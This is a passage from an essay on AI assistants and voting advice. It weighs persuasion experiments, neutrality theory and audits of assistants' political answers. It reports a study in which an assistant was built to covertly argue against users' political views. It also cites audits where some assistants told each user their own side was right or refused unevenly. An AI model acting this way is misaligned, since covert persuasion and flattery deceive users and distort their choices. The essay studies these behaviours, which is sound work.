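In all these experiments, the researchers recruited people to talk about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose assistant and had registered voters in three US states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

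The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by one point, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

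The covert campaign had few chances to persuade users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, 40% of the targeted users never saw an argument about basic income. The others mostly saw a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the covertly persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

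These findings should reassure anyone who worries that a company could secretly swing an election through small talk, but they are less reassuring about direct requests. When Ruth asks whom to vote for, she raises the subject herself, so her conversation is closer to the open one. But she is asking for advice, whereas the participants were hearing a case against something they believed. None of these experiments let voters ask their own question and then randomly gave some of them a recommendation, which would best measure the effect of answering Ruth.

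Requests for voting advice are a small share of what people ask assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. This can be consistent with Pew's survey estimate that 3% of American adults wanted suggestions on how to choose, because Pew counted people rather than conversations. If someone has 300 conversations before an election, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being a request for voting advice, there is about a 3% chance that they ask at least once. Requests probably also increase as the vote gets closer. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states holding May primaries, though only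 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

### From opinions to ballots

Conversations with AI models can change what people do, which is harder than changing what they tell a researcher. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

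Presenting facts changed the most opinions but produced the fewest signatures. The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but gained signatures mostly among people who already did. If voting works similarly, an assistant could affect an election by getting one side's supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind. A study that measures only which candidate people prefer would miss this effect.

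Voting usually takes longer than signing an online petition. Because ballots are secret, researchers also have to rely on what people say about their choices. The evidence suggests that a conversation about politics can change opinions and prompt small political acts, and that it probably changes some votes, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

### A small lean, multiplied

Even without that figure, simple arithmetic shows how reach matters. Suppose that 30% of voters ask an assistant whom to vote for, 10% of those follow its advice, and it recommends Party A to 60% of them and Party B to 40%. These numbers are invented. If the followers would otherwise have split evenly, A's lead over B changes by:

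shift in margin = share who ask × share who follow × (A's share of the advice − B's share)

= 0.30 × 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

| Scenario | Ask | Follow | Advice for A and B | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 10% | 60–40 | 0.6 points |
| As many ask as Pew's survey suggests | 3% | 10% | 60–40 | 0.06 points |
| The assistant endorses A to everyone | 30% | 10% | 100–0 | 3 points |

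In an election with ten million voters, these shifts would change the margin by 60,000, 6,000 and 300,000 votes. A shift of 6,000 votes would rarely decide a national election, though many local races are closer than that.

A 60–40 split doesn't prove that the assistant is biased. If 60% of the people who follow it have views that fit Party A, and would have voted for A anyway, the advice changes nothing. The important number is how many votes the assistant adds. In the German experiment, Gemini recommended the AfD to nearly 10 percentage points more voters than the formula did. If 3% of all voters followed advice like that, the AfD's vote share would be about 0.3 points higher than under accurate matching. A shift that small could determine whether a party enters parliament. The BSW, which Gemini hardly ever recommended, officially won 4.98% of the vote in 2025 and so missed the 5% threshold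 for seats.

Friends give lopsided advice too, but they lean in different directions. If the 30% of voters who ask were divided equally among 100 advisers, each leaning 60–40 one way or the other at random, most of their effects would cancel out. The typical net shift falls with the square root of the number of advisers, so it would be 0.6 ÷ √100, or 0.06 points. With a million friends giving the advice, it would be too small to matter.

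The advisers' leanings have to be independent for this to work. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, the typical shift never falls below about 0.4 points, however many advisers there are. Assistants' leanings seem to be more correlated than friends' leanings are. Stray and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested leaned liberal by default. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's views, even though users rated the models very differently.

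This is partly offset because a single assistant doesn't push everyone the same way. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models shift towards the position that a question's wording implies. An assistant that agrees with everybody changes the vote margin less than one with a fixed preference, though it may make both sides more certain of their views.

An assistant that gives many voters the same tactical advice can also make its own forecast come true. Claude advised Mia Taylor to back Karen Bass to keep a Republican out. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Bass and Nithya Raman both reached the general election, so the advice was unnecessary but harmless. If an assistant had given that advice to every liberal in the city and they had followed it, Raman might have been eliminated because the assistant rated her the weaker candidate. A friend's forecast can also be wrong, but a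 friend advises too few voters to change the result.

### What Condorcet's jury theorem adds

Aside from concerns about fairness between parties, shared advice may make the electorate as a whole less likely to choose well, even if the advice is better than most voters' own judgment.

It rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is right, and each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one. If their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. This happens because individual mistakes largely cancel out, while the slight tendency to be right adds up.

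With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.84

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. Now suppose all 101 follow a single adviser who is right 70% of the time. Each voter's chance of being right rises from 55% to 70%, but the majority's chance falls from 84% to 70%, because everyone is wrong whenever the adviser is wrong.

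The loss doesn't require everybody to follow. In this table, the voters who don't follow the adviser still decide independently.

| Followers among 101 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 11 | 81% |
| 21 | 72% |
| 101 | 70% |

Having a few voters follow the adviser helps slightly, because the adviser knows more than they do. By the time a fifth of voters follow it, nearly all the advantage of independent voting is gone.

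In a very large electorate where voters decide independently and are each right 55% of the time, the majority would almost never choose wrongly. A mistaken adviser could overturn that result only if more than one voter in 11 (about 9%) followed it. The 3% in the example of reach would be too few. But if voters are right just 51% of the time, the threshold falls to one in 51 (about 2%), and 3% would be enough.

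The theorem assumes that the election has a right answer. This is reasonable for some questions voters decide, such as which of two candidates is honest or whose plan would cut emissions at lower cost. It is much less reasonable when Ruth wants lower taxes and her neighbour wants better-funded schools, because both can vote correctly by their own standards and still disagree. Shared errors matter even then, because an assistant that often mistakes conservatives for supporters of a more radical party makes the election a less accurate record of what voters wanted.

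Other assumptions are also doubtful. Voters' errors were never independent, because voters already share newspapers, party loyalties and family backgrounds. The fall from 84% to 70% therefore exaggerates the harm an assistant would do. The theorem also reverses if voters are usually wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and following the adviser would be much better. The theorem is an argument against assistants only if voters would do better than a coin toss without them.

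What the theorem does show, I think fairly convincingly, is that helping voters judge is safer than judging for them.

If factual help raised each of the 101 voters' chance of being right from 55% to 60% and left their errors independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

### Newspapers, rival assistants and sceptical users

Newspapers also reach millions of people, and Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that biased papers and broadcasters influence their audiences. Yet few people conclude that editors should stop endorsing candidates. One reason is that a country's papers usually differ in their politics, so their endorsements partly cancel out. An opposing party can also read an editorial and answer it the next morning, but it can't see what an assistant told 100,000 people in private.

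Conversation is also more persuasive than print. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model changed opinions 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. These are differences of degree, and a country with one dominant broadcaster has much the same problem. An AI assistant differs more sharply from a friend, whose errors reach only a few people.

Competition between assistants would help if their leanings differed, but several companies now train their models on much the same writing, and the four chatbots in the Dutch test recommended the same two parties for most profiles. Competition could also reward assistants that flatter their users, which would reduce their effect on the vote margin without improving anyone's judgement.

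Users resist AI persuasion, especially when warned about it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and this made ChatGPT less persuasive. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists on points where participants disagreed with that consensus. A warning can therefore make people resist good information as well as bad, and it doesn't make the advice more accurate.

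A more basic problem for the argument from scale is that balanced replies influence people too. The neutral version of GPT-3.5 moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on some little-known policies. Helpful information is supposed to change some minds, and if mass influence were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to publish a good voter guide. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan AI voter guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than those who used their usual sources. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found in *BallotBot* that Californians with a chatbot based on the official voter guide answered in-depth questions about ballot measures better than those with the ordinary digital guide.

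### Which responses the argument counts against

An assistant's wide reach counts most heavily against endorsement, because the assistant pushes everyone who follows it in the same direction and its mistakes can't cancel out. At today's level of use, the effect on most elections would be small, so avoiding endorsements is largely a precaution. Voters would lose little, since few of those whom reporters interviewed wanted the assistant's own preference, and delaying the precaution would do more harm as more people asked how to vote.

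The case against matching is weaker and depends on accuracy. A good match points voters to different parties according to their own priorities, so if matching changes the result, it does so through the voters' views. A systematic error, such as Gemini's surplus of AfD matches, acts like a small endorsement. Before an election, developers could check for such errors by running thousands of voter profiles through the assistant and comparing its recommendations with the results of a published formula. They could then release the totals for each party. An assistant that fails this test should stop naming a best match until the developer fixes the problem.

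The argument is weakest against balanced presentation, provided that the replies are accurate and don't all leave out the same party or inconvenient fact. Declining avoids pushing millions of voters towards the same candidate, unless the refusals are unequal, in which case that bias spreads just as widely. Declining also gives up the gains that the voter-guide experiments found, which would grow with the number of users just as the errors would.

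## Liberal neutrality and a private assistant

If a government printed "We recommend Party A" on the ballot paper, most people would object that it was misusing its power, even if the message swayed no voters. Liberal neutrality is the best-known philosophical account of such limits on government power, so it is a natural place to look for a rule about what an assistant may tell Ruth.

### Power over people who disagree

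Liberal neutrality grew out of religious toleration. European states slowly learned that they could govern people of different churches without ruling on which church was right, and twentieth-century liberals extended the lesson to every view of how to live. Dworkin argued in *Liberalism* (1978) that political decisions should be, as far as possible, "independent of any particular conception of the good life". A conception of the good life is a view about what makes a life worth living, such as serving God or making great art. He reasoned that because citizens hold different conceptions, a government that prefers one of them doesn't treat all citizens as equals.

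Charles Larmore wrote in 1987 that the state should be able to justify its decisions without presuming that any one conception of the good life is intrinsically superior. Koppelman (2014), in *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality*, quotes this and several similar formulas, and complains that Dworkin did very little to defend his own. Larmore defended his by arguing that reasonable people disagree about the good life just as they disagree about religion.

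John Rawls developed this thought furthest, in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and again in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). In the later essay, he says that free institutions normally produce many conflicting but reasonable doctrines. People weigh complicated evidence differently and have lived different lives, so they can disagree without being stupid or dishonest. Yet they hold power over each other. If Ruth's neighbours vote for a carbon tax, she has to pay it too. Rawls therefore thinks it proper to use political power only when we sincerely believe our reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them. "It will prevent floods" can pass this test even if some citizens doubt it, but "My scripture forbids it" fails because people of other faiths have no cause to accept it.

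*Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) describes checking a policy by removing any support its justification gets from controversial claims about the meaning of life or ultimate human nature, then seeing whether the remaining reasons are enough.

Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) defends a demanding version of liberal neutrality. Quong objects even to state subsidies for worthwhile pastimes. Although these subsidies don't force anyone to take part, he argues that they imply citizens would choose badly without the incentive.

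### Aim, justification, effects and treatment

Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for neutrality, although there is considerable confusion about what it is. Patten (2012), in an article with the same title, distinguishes four meanings of the term. We can see what each would require of an assistant if, for now, we treat the assistant as the state and political parties as conceptions of the good life.

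Neutrality of aim forbids any reply designed to make a party more or less successful. Even an endorsement could comply, because a developer that trains its model to give an honest opinion on request may not care who wins.

Neutrality of justification forbids replies based on a judgement that one party is better. It rules out endorsing a party but allows matching a voter to one, as long as the voter supplies the priorities. According to Lowry, most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality say they mean neutrality of justification.

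Patten thinks both of these permit too much. He imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true. Their motives are neutral, but the policy plainly favours one church. A company could similarly have its assistant recommend the governing party to every undecided user because that reply draws the fewest complaints.

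Neutrality of effects would address this. It forbids any reply that makes one party more successful, compared with some baseline, unless other measures offset the effect. Whether declining is neutral depends on that baseline. Declining is ideal compared with a world without assistants, since it changes no votes. But it preserves an advantage for famous parties that they wouldn't have in an election where voters knew all the parties.

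Accurate matching does badly if neutrality is judged by how people would have voted without assistants. Suppose 1,000 users would have split 620, 330 and 50 between Parties A, B and C, but accurate matches lead 20 people to switch from A to C and 30 from B to C. Party C's vote doubles because 50 people have learned that it agrees with them. To keep its effects neutral, the assistant would have to hide the match from those 50 people. Philosophers mostly gave up on this kind of neutrality for similar reasons. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, sees no feasible way to make laws neutral in their effects, and Patten notes that even the basic liberties make life harder for unpopular groups whose members are now free to leave.

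Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires equal help rather than equal results. He describes a town that opens a field to anybody who wants to play a team sport. Many softball players use it, but there are too few cricketers for a game. The town has still treated the two sports equally, because it gave both the same permission.

A state can do this in several ways, each of which resembles a reply Ruth might get. It can stay out of a matter, as it does when it separates church and state, and an assistant that declines does much the same. It can give each group its own equivalent, as a council does by building squash courts as well as a skateboard park, and a balanced answer does this by giving each party a paragraph. Or it can run one service that nearly everyone values, such as a fire brigade that protects synagogues and every other building. Telling people where to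 vote is a service of this kind, and matching arguably is too, since it helps the voters of any party find it.

| Kind of neutrality | Declining | Balanced presentation | Matching | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the developer doesn't care who wins |
| Justification | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the voter sets the priorities | Forbidden |
| Effects, compared with having no assistant | Allowed | Forbidden if one party gains | Forbidden if one party gains | Forbidden if one party gains |
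| Treatment | Allowed if the refusals are equal | Allowed if the coverage is equivalent | Allowed if one rule covers every party | Forbidden |

A developer that promises "neutrality" without saying which kind has therefore promised Ruth very little. Neutrality of treatment is the most useful kind for an assistant, partly because testers can check it by comparing replies, while they can't see a company's motives and can rarely measure its effect on an election.

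### Whether a principle for states binds a company

Dworkin, Larmore, Rawls, Quong and Patten were all writing about governments. Rawls limits the reasons that judges, officials, candidates and their campaign managers may give, but he explicitly exempts churches, universities and "media of any kind". A newspaper may therefore endorse Party A on religious grounds without violating his limits, and a chatbot seems to belong in the same category as the newspaper.

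Rawls drew the line there because of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* cites him, Larmore and Quong as linking the demand for justification to the state's power to force people to comply. OpenAI can't fine Ruth for ignoring its advice. Patten adds that fairness gives the state a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. His main example is a council that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility. People who dislike lacrosse have to pay for other people's hobby, whereas nobody has to pay for an assistant.

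One reply is that voting is itself a use of coercive power. Rawls describes citizens as people who "exercise ultimate political power as a collective body", and when Ruth votes she helps decide what her neighbours must pay. Whoever advises millions of voters influences how that power is used. But so does a newspaper and, to a small degree, Ruth's brother, and hardly anyone thinks they must be neutral.

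Fisher and colleagues point out that the US First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and that in the 2024 *NetChoice* litigation the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of posts as protected speech. Courts don't have to extend that protection to everything a model generates. A right to speak also limits only what the government can demand, and doesn't settle what the company ought to do, just as readers can blame a newspaper for unfairness that the law allows.

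Competition is another argument for leaving companies free. If Ruth dislikes one assistant's politics, she can install another in a few minutes, whereas she can't easily change governments. But switching helps her less while the rivals lean the same way.

On the other side, Fisher and colleagues state that the abstract principles of neutrality also apply to private actors such as AI developers, but they give little argument for this. The best argument is probably that power needs a check whoever holds it, and advising much of the electorate would be a kind of power. Some users may also come to depend on one assistant because it came with their phone or remembers years of their conversations. But few people ask chatbots how to vote so far, so this dependence is still mostly a prediction.

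A related argument compares assistants to public utilities. A telephone company must serve all customers on equal terms and can't drop calls from one party's canvassers. But it only carries other people's words, while an assistant composes its own. Broadcasting is perhaps a closer comparison. From 1949 to 1987, the American fairness doctrine required licensed broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial public issues. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, largely because frequencies were scarce. In 1974, it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Assistants aren't scarce in the way that frequencies were.

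On balance, liberal neutrality doesn't bind a company in the way it binds a state, but a company can take on a more modest duty through what it offers. If it sells an assistant to everybody as a fair source of information, it invites users to rely on the assistant as they might rely on a librarian, and it wrongs them if the assistant covertly promotes one party. This duty grows stronger as more people rely on the product. A party that launches an assistant under its own name makes no such offer, so its assistant can endorse the party's candidates.

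Liberal neutrality still applies to governments when they buy assistants or write rules for them. The United States, for example, has issued an order on neutrality in the models it purchases.

### From views of life to political parties

Even a neutral state could take sides between parties. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* explains that the principle needs a distinction between conceptions of the good, about which the state must be neutral, and principles of right, about which it need not be. Dworkin made a neutral argument for same-sex marriage, a subject on which parties were bitterly divided. If Party A wanted to pay people to attend church because religious lives are better, liberal neutrality would count against the policy, and an assistant that applied the principle literally would have to tell Ruth so.

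Her own three issues, whom to tax, whom to admit and how fast to cut emissions, are mostly questions of justice mixed with questions of fact, so Dworkin's formula has little bearing on them. It doesn't even fully explain what is wrong with the recommendation on the ballot paper, since a government might favour Party A for its tax policy and have no view on how anyone should live.

If disagreement among reasonable people requires neutrality about the good life, it seems to require neutrality about justice too, because reasonable people also disagree about justice. Rawls accepts that they do. He allows for a family of reasonable political conceptions, including some Catholic ideas of the common good, and doesn't expect votes to be unanimous. Quong denies that the two kinds of disagreement are alike. In his view, reasonable citizens who disagree about justice still argue from shared values such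 as freedom and fairness, so a government can act on one side's view and give reasons that the other side recognises. People who disagree about God may have no such common starting point.

Quong's answer works better for a government than for an assistant. A government has to set some tax rate, and any rate will please one party more than another. An assistant can describe the competing rates without endorsing one, so it can't justify taking sides by saying it had no choice.

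Fairness in elections is a more convincing reason to extend liberal neutrality to a private assistant. Citizens who disagree about justice settle what to do by voting, and the losers have reason to accept the result only if the procedure was fair to them. A polling official who tells Ruth to vote for Party B therefore does wrong, even if Party B deserves to win. An assistant shares the official's duty to be fair to the extent that it does a similar job, by telling voters where to go and what their choices are.

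Koppelman lists other grounds for keeping the state out of a question, and some apply fairly well to assistants. One is that the state is likely to get the question wrong, and Gemini's surplus of AfD recommendations suggests that assistants are likely to get party choice wrong. Another is that the state should avoid needlessly destructive controversy. His argument from moral pluralism, that many ways of life are good and the state shouldn't prefer any of them, applies poorly to assistants, because Ruth can believe that monks and musicians live equally well without believing that all seven parties would govern equally well.

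### The claim that neutrality is impossible

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that complete neutrality is impossible. In Dai and Xiao's summary, any serious political morality affects which ideals flourish. They note that Rawls also thought neutrality of effect impossible and trying to achieve it futile. Fisher and colleagues apply Raz's claim to AI and add several arguments of uneven quality.

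Critics say neutrality contradicts itself because it already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Patten replies that the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. That reason isn't neutral, but the United States would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. An assistant can likewise treat parties alike because its developer cares about fair elections.

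Fisher and colleagues also say that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because the middle is a position too. This is a fair criticism of an assistant that steers everyone towards the centre, but an assistant that sets out all the parties' positions isn't recommending the middle one. They then argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side. This is true, and it counts against neutrality of effects, but it has little bearing on neutrality of treatment.

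The technical argument is harder to answer. Developers can't remove every bias from the training text or from the people who grade replies. Because models generate text partly at random, a model could lean towards Party A in half its replies and towards Party B in the other half. It would be neutral on average, but Ruth would read only one reply, and that reply would favour one of the parties.

Perfect neutrality is therefore too much to ask. Fisher and colleagues accept this and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Suppose testers swap the parties' names in 100 questions, and one model's tone changes in 30 replies while another's changes in three. Neither model is perfectly neutral, but the second is clearly closer. Fisher and colleagues also concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who admits that it rests on particular values.

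But degrees of neutrality can only be compared within one kind of neutrality. Giving little-known Party C extra space, for example, would make the effects more equal for well-informed voters but the treatment of the parties less equal.

### Views outside reasonable disagreement

No version of the principle covers every view. For Rawls, a reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy and equal basic liberties. He thinks no reasons could justify slavery, or denying women the vote, to the people who would suffer from it. His examples of unreasonable doctrines include the divine right of monarchs, dictatorship and many forms of religious fundamentalism. Patten reaches a similar limit by basing neutrality on each person's fair opportunity to pursue the life she values. Somebody who wants to take that opportunity from others can't consistently demand neutral treatment for that aim.

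These limits exclude few views. They rule out those that reject democratic equality, but allow many that most people find foolish or harsh. Ruth's wish for tighter immigration limits and her neighbour's wish for open borders are both clearly allowed. A plan to strip naturalised citizens of the vote because of their religion would be excluded. False claims about emissions are a separate matter, since the assistant can correct them without calling anyone's values unreasonable.

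Neutrality can't draw the line by itself. Koppelman observes that we can't tell from a list of acceptable ways of life whether another one belongs on it, so someone has to argue the case on its merits. In a democracy, courts and legislatures do this in public, and citizens can challenge them. Under Germany's constitution, for instance, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. At an AI developer, a few employees may draw the line in an internal document, and they will be tempted to count whatever embarrasses the company as unreasonable.

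It would be sensible for developers to let public institutions decide, where possible, which parties an assistant includes. If a party is lawfully on the ballot, the assistant should include it and describe its programme accurately, including any plan to restrict other people's rights. Rawls gives this some support, because he would settle the toleration of reasonable and unreasonable doctrines by the same principles of justice. The assistant need not flatter a party that plans to restrict rights, and it could decline to match a voter with a party based on her wish to disenfranchise her neighbours.

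### What neutrality permits

Declining is neutral when every party's supporters get the same refusal. This standard is easy to meet, since even a useless assistant that picked a party at random would treat the parties alike. Neutrality limits the kinds of help Ruth may get but doesn't determine how much she should get, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer declining to a fair comparison.

An assistant that endorses a party fails to be neutral both in its justification and in its treatment of users. A private company may still have a legal right to offer such an assistant, and an openly partisan one would not deceive anyone. But a general assistant that endorsed Party B would break the promise of fair service that attracted Party A's supporters.

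Balanced presentation fits the principle well if the coverage is equivalent. Matching may be just as neutral, although many people assume otherwise because the assistant ends by naming a party. The assistant can apply the same rule to Ruth and her neighbour and name different parties, just as softball players and cricketers got different amounts of use from the same field.

A branch of economics called social choice theory, which studies methods of voting, has a precise test for whether a rule favours an option because of its name. Let *f* be the matching rule, *x* the voter's positions, *w* the importance she gives them, and *z* the list of party platforms. Let π be any reshuffling of the platforms among the parties. The rule is neutral if:

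*f*(*x*, *w*, π*z*) = π*f*(*x*, *w*, *z*)

If two parties exchange platforms, a recommendation for one must become a recommendation for the other. Leaving aside ties, the congruence formula meets this requirement because it uses only the parties' positions. If the two parties in Ruth's first calculation exchanged platforms, they would also exchange scores, and the formula would recommend B. The chatbots in the Dutch test, whose recommendations favoured two parties, almost certainly do not meet the requirement.

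A good match may even leave the developer less room for bias than a balanced reply does. Somebody has to choose the issues in both cases, but the formula then fixes the result, while a balanced reply requires new decisions about emphasis and wording every time. However, the formula leaves out character, so a developer could choose it to hurt a party that campaigns on its leader's competence. Publishing the formula and the list of issues well before the campaign would make such a choice easier to spot.

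Rawls might have had a different reservation about matching. He thought that voters should ideally think of themselves as legislators and ask which laws they could justify to everyone else. If Ruth asks only which party would be best for her bakery, an accurate match makes it easier for her to skip that question. But Rawls regarded asking it as a moral duty and said that making it a legal one would be incompatible with freedom of speech, so a neutral assistant can let Ruth decide whether to ask it.

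## Perfectionism and the promotion of good citizenship

Rawls would leave Ruth legally free to vote with only her bakery in mind. A perfectionist might want the assistant to help her do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists consider things like friendship and knowledge good in themselves, not because people desire them, and think institutions may promote them. For example, a city acts on a perfectionist reason when it funds a museum because art enriches people's lives rather than because voters asked for one.

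In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that people need autonomy to live well, and that they have it only if they can choose among enough worthwhile options. He thinks the state should help provide those options, but in the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) he allows the law to use force only to prevent harm. A government may therefore subsidise theatres but may not punish people for not going to them.

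Raz also thinks that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good, and that bad options add nothing to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls these claims too strong, and Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate choice. Wall's view seems more plausible for elections, because Ruth could hardly take credit for rejecting a bad party if an assistant had hidden it from her.

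George Sher's *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) argues that every government, whether it means to or not, shapes its citizens' preferences in ways that bypass their reasoning, so doing this deliberately need not reduce their autonomy any further. An assistant also has to name some party first, and on Sher's reasoning it might as well name the best one. But an assistant can shuffle the order so that its influence on different users roughly cancels out. Deliberately putting one party first would push all of them the same way.

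Wall's *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998) defends promoting valuable pursuits alongside a strong commitment to autonomy. It also distinguishes measures that strengthen people's ability to choose from those that steer them towards particular choices. A perfectionist who cares mainly about true ends will want people to choose what is in fact good, while one who counts autonomy as part of a good life will also want the choice to be their own. Colburn's *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy* (2010) defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what makes a life valuable and living accordingly. Hurka's *Perfectionism* (2021) observes that whether perfectionism favours liberty depends largely on whether it counts self-direction as a good.

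### What a perfectionist could want from an assistant

Suppose Ruth asks whom to vote for, and the assistant has concluded that Party B would govern better. A perfectionist who cares about true ends could want it to say so. But perfectionism is a theory of good lives, and an election is mostly about justice and policy, so the perfectionist has to add that people live better under a better government, or that voting well is part of being a good citizen.

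A perfectionist who values autonomy could prefer a fifth response, coaching, in which the assistant asks questions and tests the user's reasons to help her reach a better-considered choice of her own. It might ask Ruth why she wants tighter immigration limits, what evidence would change her mind, and how her tax preference would affect neighbours who don't own businesses. In matching, the assistant also asks questions, but only to find out what her priorities are, not to test whether she has good reasons for them.

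The same perfectionist could instead want the assistant to decline, in the hope that Ruth will read the manifestos and argue with her friends. A teacher does something similar by refusing to give a pupil the answer. But the pupil has to come back to class, whereas Ruth can vote on a guess or not vote at all. Declining improves her citizenship only if she then reads and argues, and nobody has shown that voters do so after an assistant declines.

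### How coaching might work

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues for assistants that question people as Socrates did. If a question makes Ruth see that two of her beliefs conflict, and she drops one, the new view is hers even though the question came from a machine. Koralus tests a judgement by whether it would survive a suitable range of further questions. The range must be limited because someone who tried to answer every possible question would never decide anything.

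*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a tutor that does something like this. It breaks an argument into a claim, its grounds and the assumption connecting them, then picks a question about the weak part. Ruth might claim that the country should admit fewer people, on the grounds that rents are rising, which assumes that immigration raises rents. The tutor would ask about that assumption, not her claim, and she might find better grounds for the claim.

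Some evidence from teaching is encouraging. In *SocraticAI*, Sunil and Thakkar (2025) gave computer science students a tutor that required well-formed questions and limited daily use. Within two to three weeks, the students went from making vague requests for help to breaking problems into parts, and over 75% wrote substantive reflections. But the students had a course to pass, while Ruth has only three days and may just want a candidate's name.

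Coaching can also become covert endorsement. Asking "How will your grandchildren judge this vote?" pushes Ruth towards the party with the stronger climate plan. Koralus accepts that questions can be manipulative, and says that the questioner must itself be trying to find the truth. A developer could at least check that the assistant questions supporters of every party equally hard. In a passage Stray and colleagues quote, Mill advises meeting opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A coach could follow this advice by giving Ruth the best case against whichever party she prefers.

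### The claim that silence helps the worse side

Suppose Party B's climate plan would save thousands of lives, Party A's would save none, and the parties otherwise differ little. Suppose also that an assistant has good grounds for believing this. When Ruth asks whom to vote for, it gives her a balanced summary and she picks A. A perfectionist could complain that the assistant protected its reputation for fairness at the expense of the people who will die, and that withholding a well-grounded judgment about which choice is worse helps the worse side.

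This argument depends heavily on the word "helps". A postman who delivers both parties' leaflets leaves the worse party better off than if he had thrown its leaflets away, but nobody thinks he should throw them away. Even if inaction favours the stronger side, as Fisher and colleagues say, that side may well be the better one. Koralus makes the related point that governments must often allow things they would have no right to do themselves.

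The perfectionist can drop the word and argue simply that speaking would do more good. Whether it would depends on how the assistant's judgement compares with that of its followers. Let *p* be the chance that it names the better of two parties, and *q* the chance that a follower would have chosen that party anyway. The expected change in the better party's lead is:

change in lead = 2 × share of voters who follow × (*p* − *q*)

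If 3% of voters follow the assistant, with *p* at 0.70 and *q* at 0.55, the better party gains 0.9 percentage points on average. If those voters would have been right 75% of the time on their own, the better party loses 0.3 points. The assistant therefore has to be right more often than its followers would have been, not just more than half the time.

### Whether the assistant is a good enough judge

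Nobody has measured *p* for a real election, and measuring it would require agreement on which party was better. Consistency is easier to test. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In each, the scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer.

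On abortion, GPT took positions that matched each user's own. An assistant that tells both sides they are right isn't judging the question. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Gemma, a Google model, refused everyone, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. The results also changed between versions, since an earlier Grok had agreed with liberals too.

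The assistants did much better on settled questions. Five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism, whoever was asking. This partly supports the perfectionist, because an assistant may be reliable enough to say that a party's central factual claim is false, or that its programme would destroy equal citizenship. However, Ruth's choice depends on how to weigh small firms, immigration and emissions against each other, which isn't a settled question.

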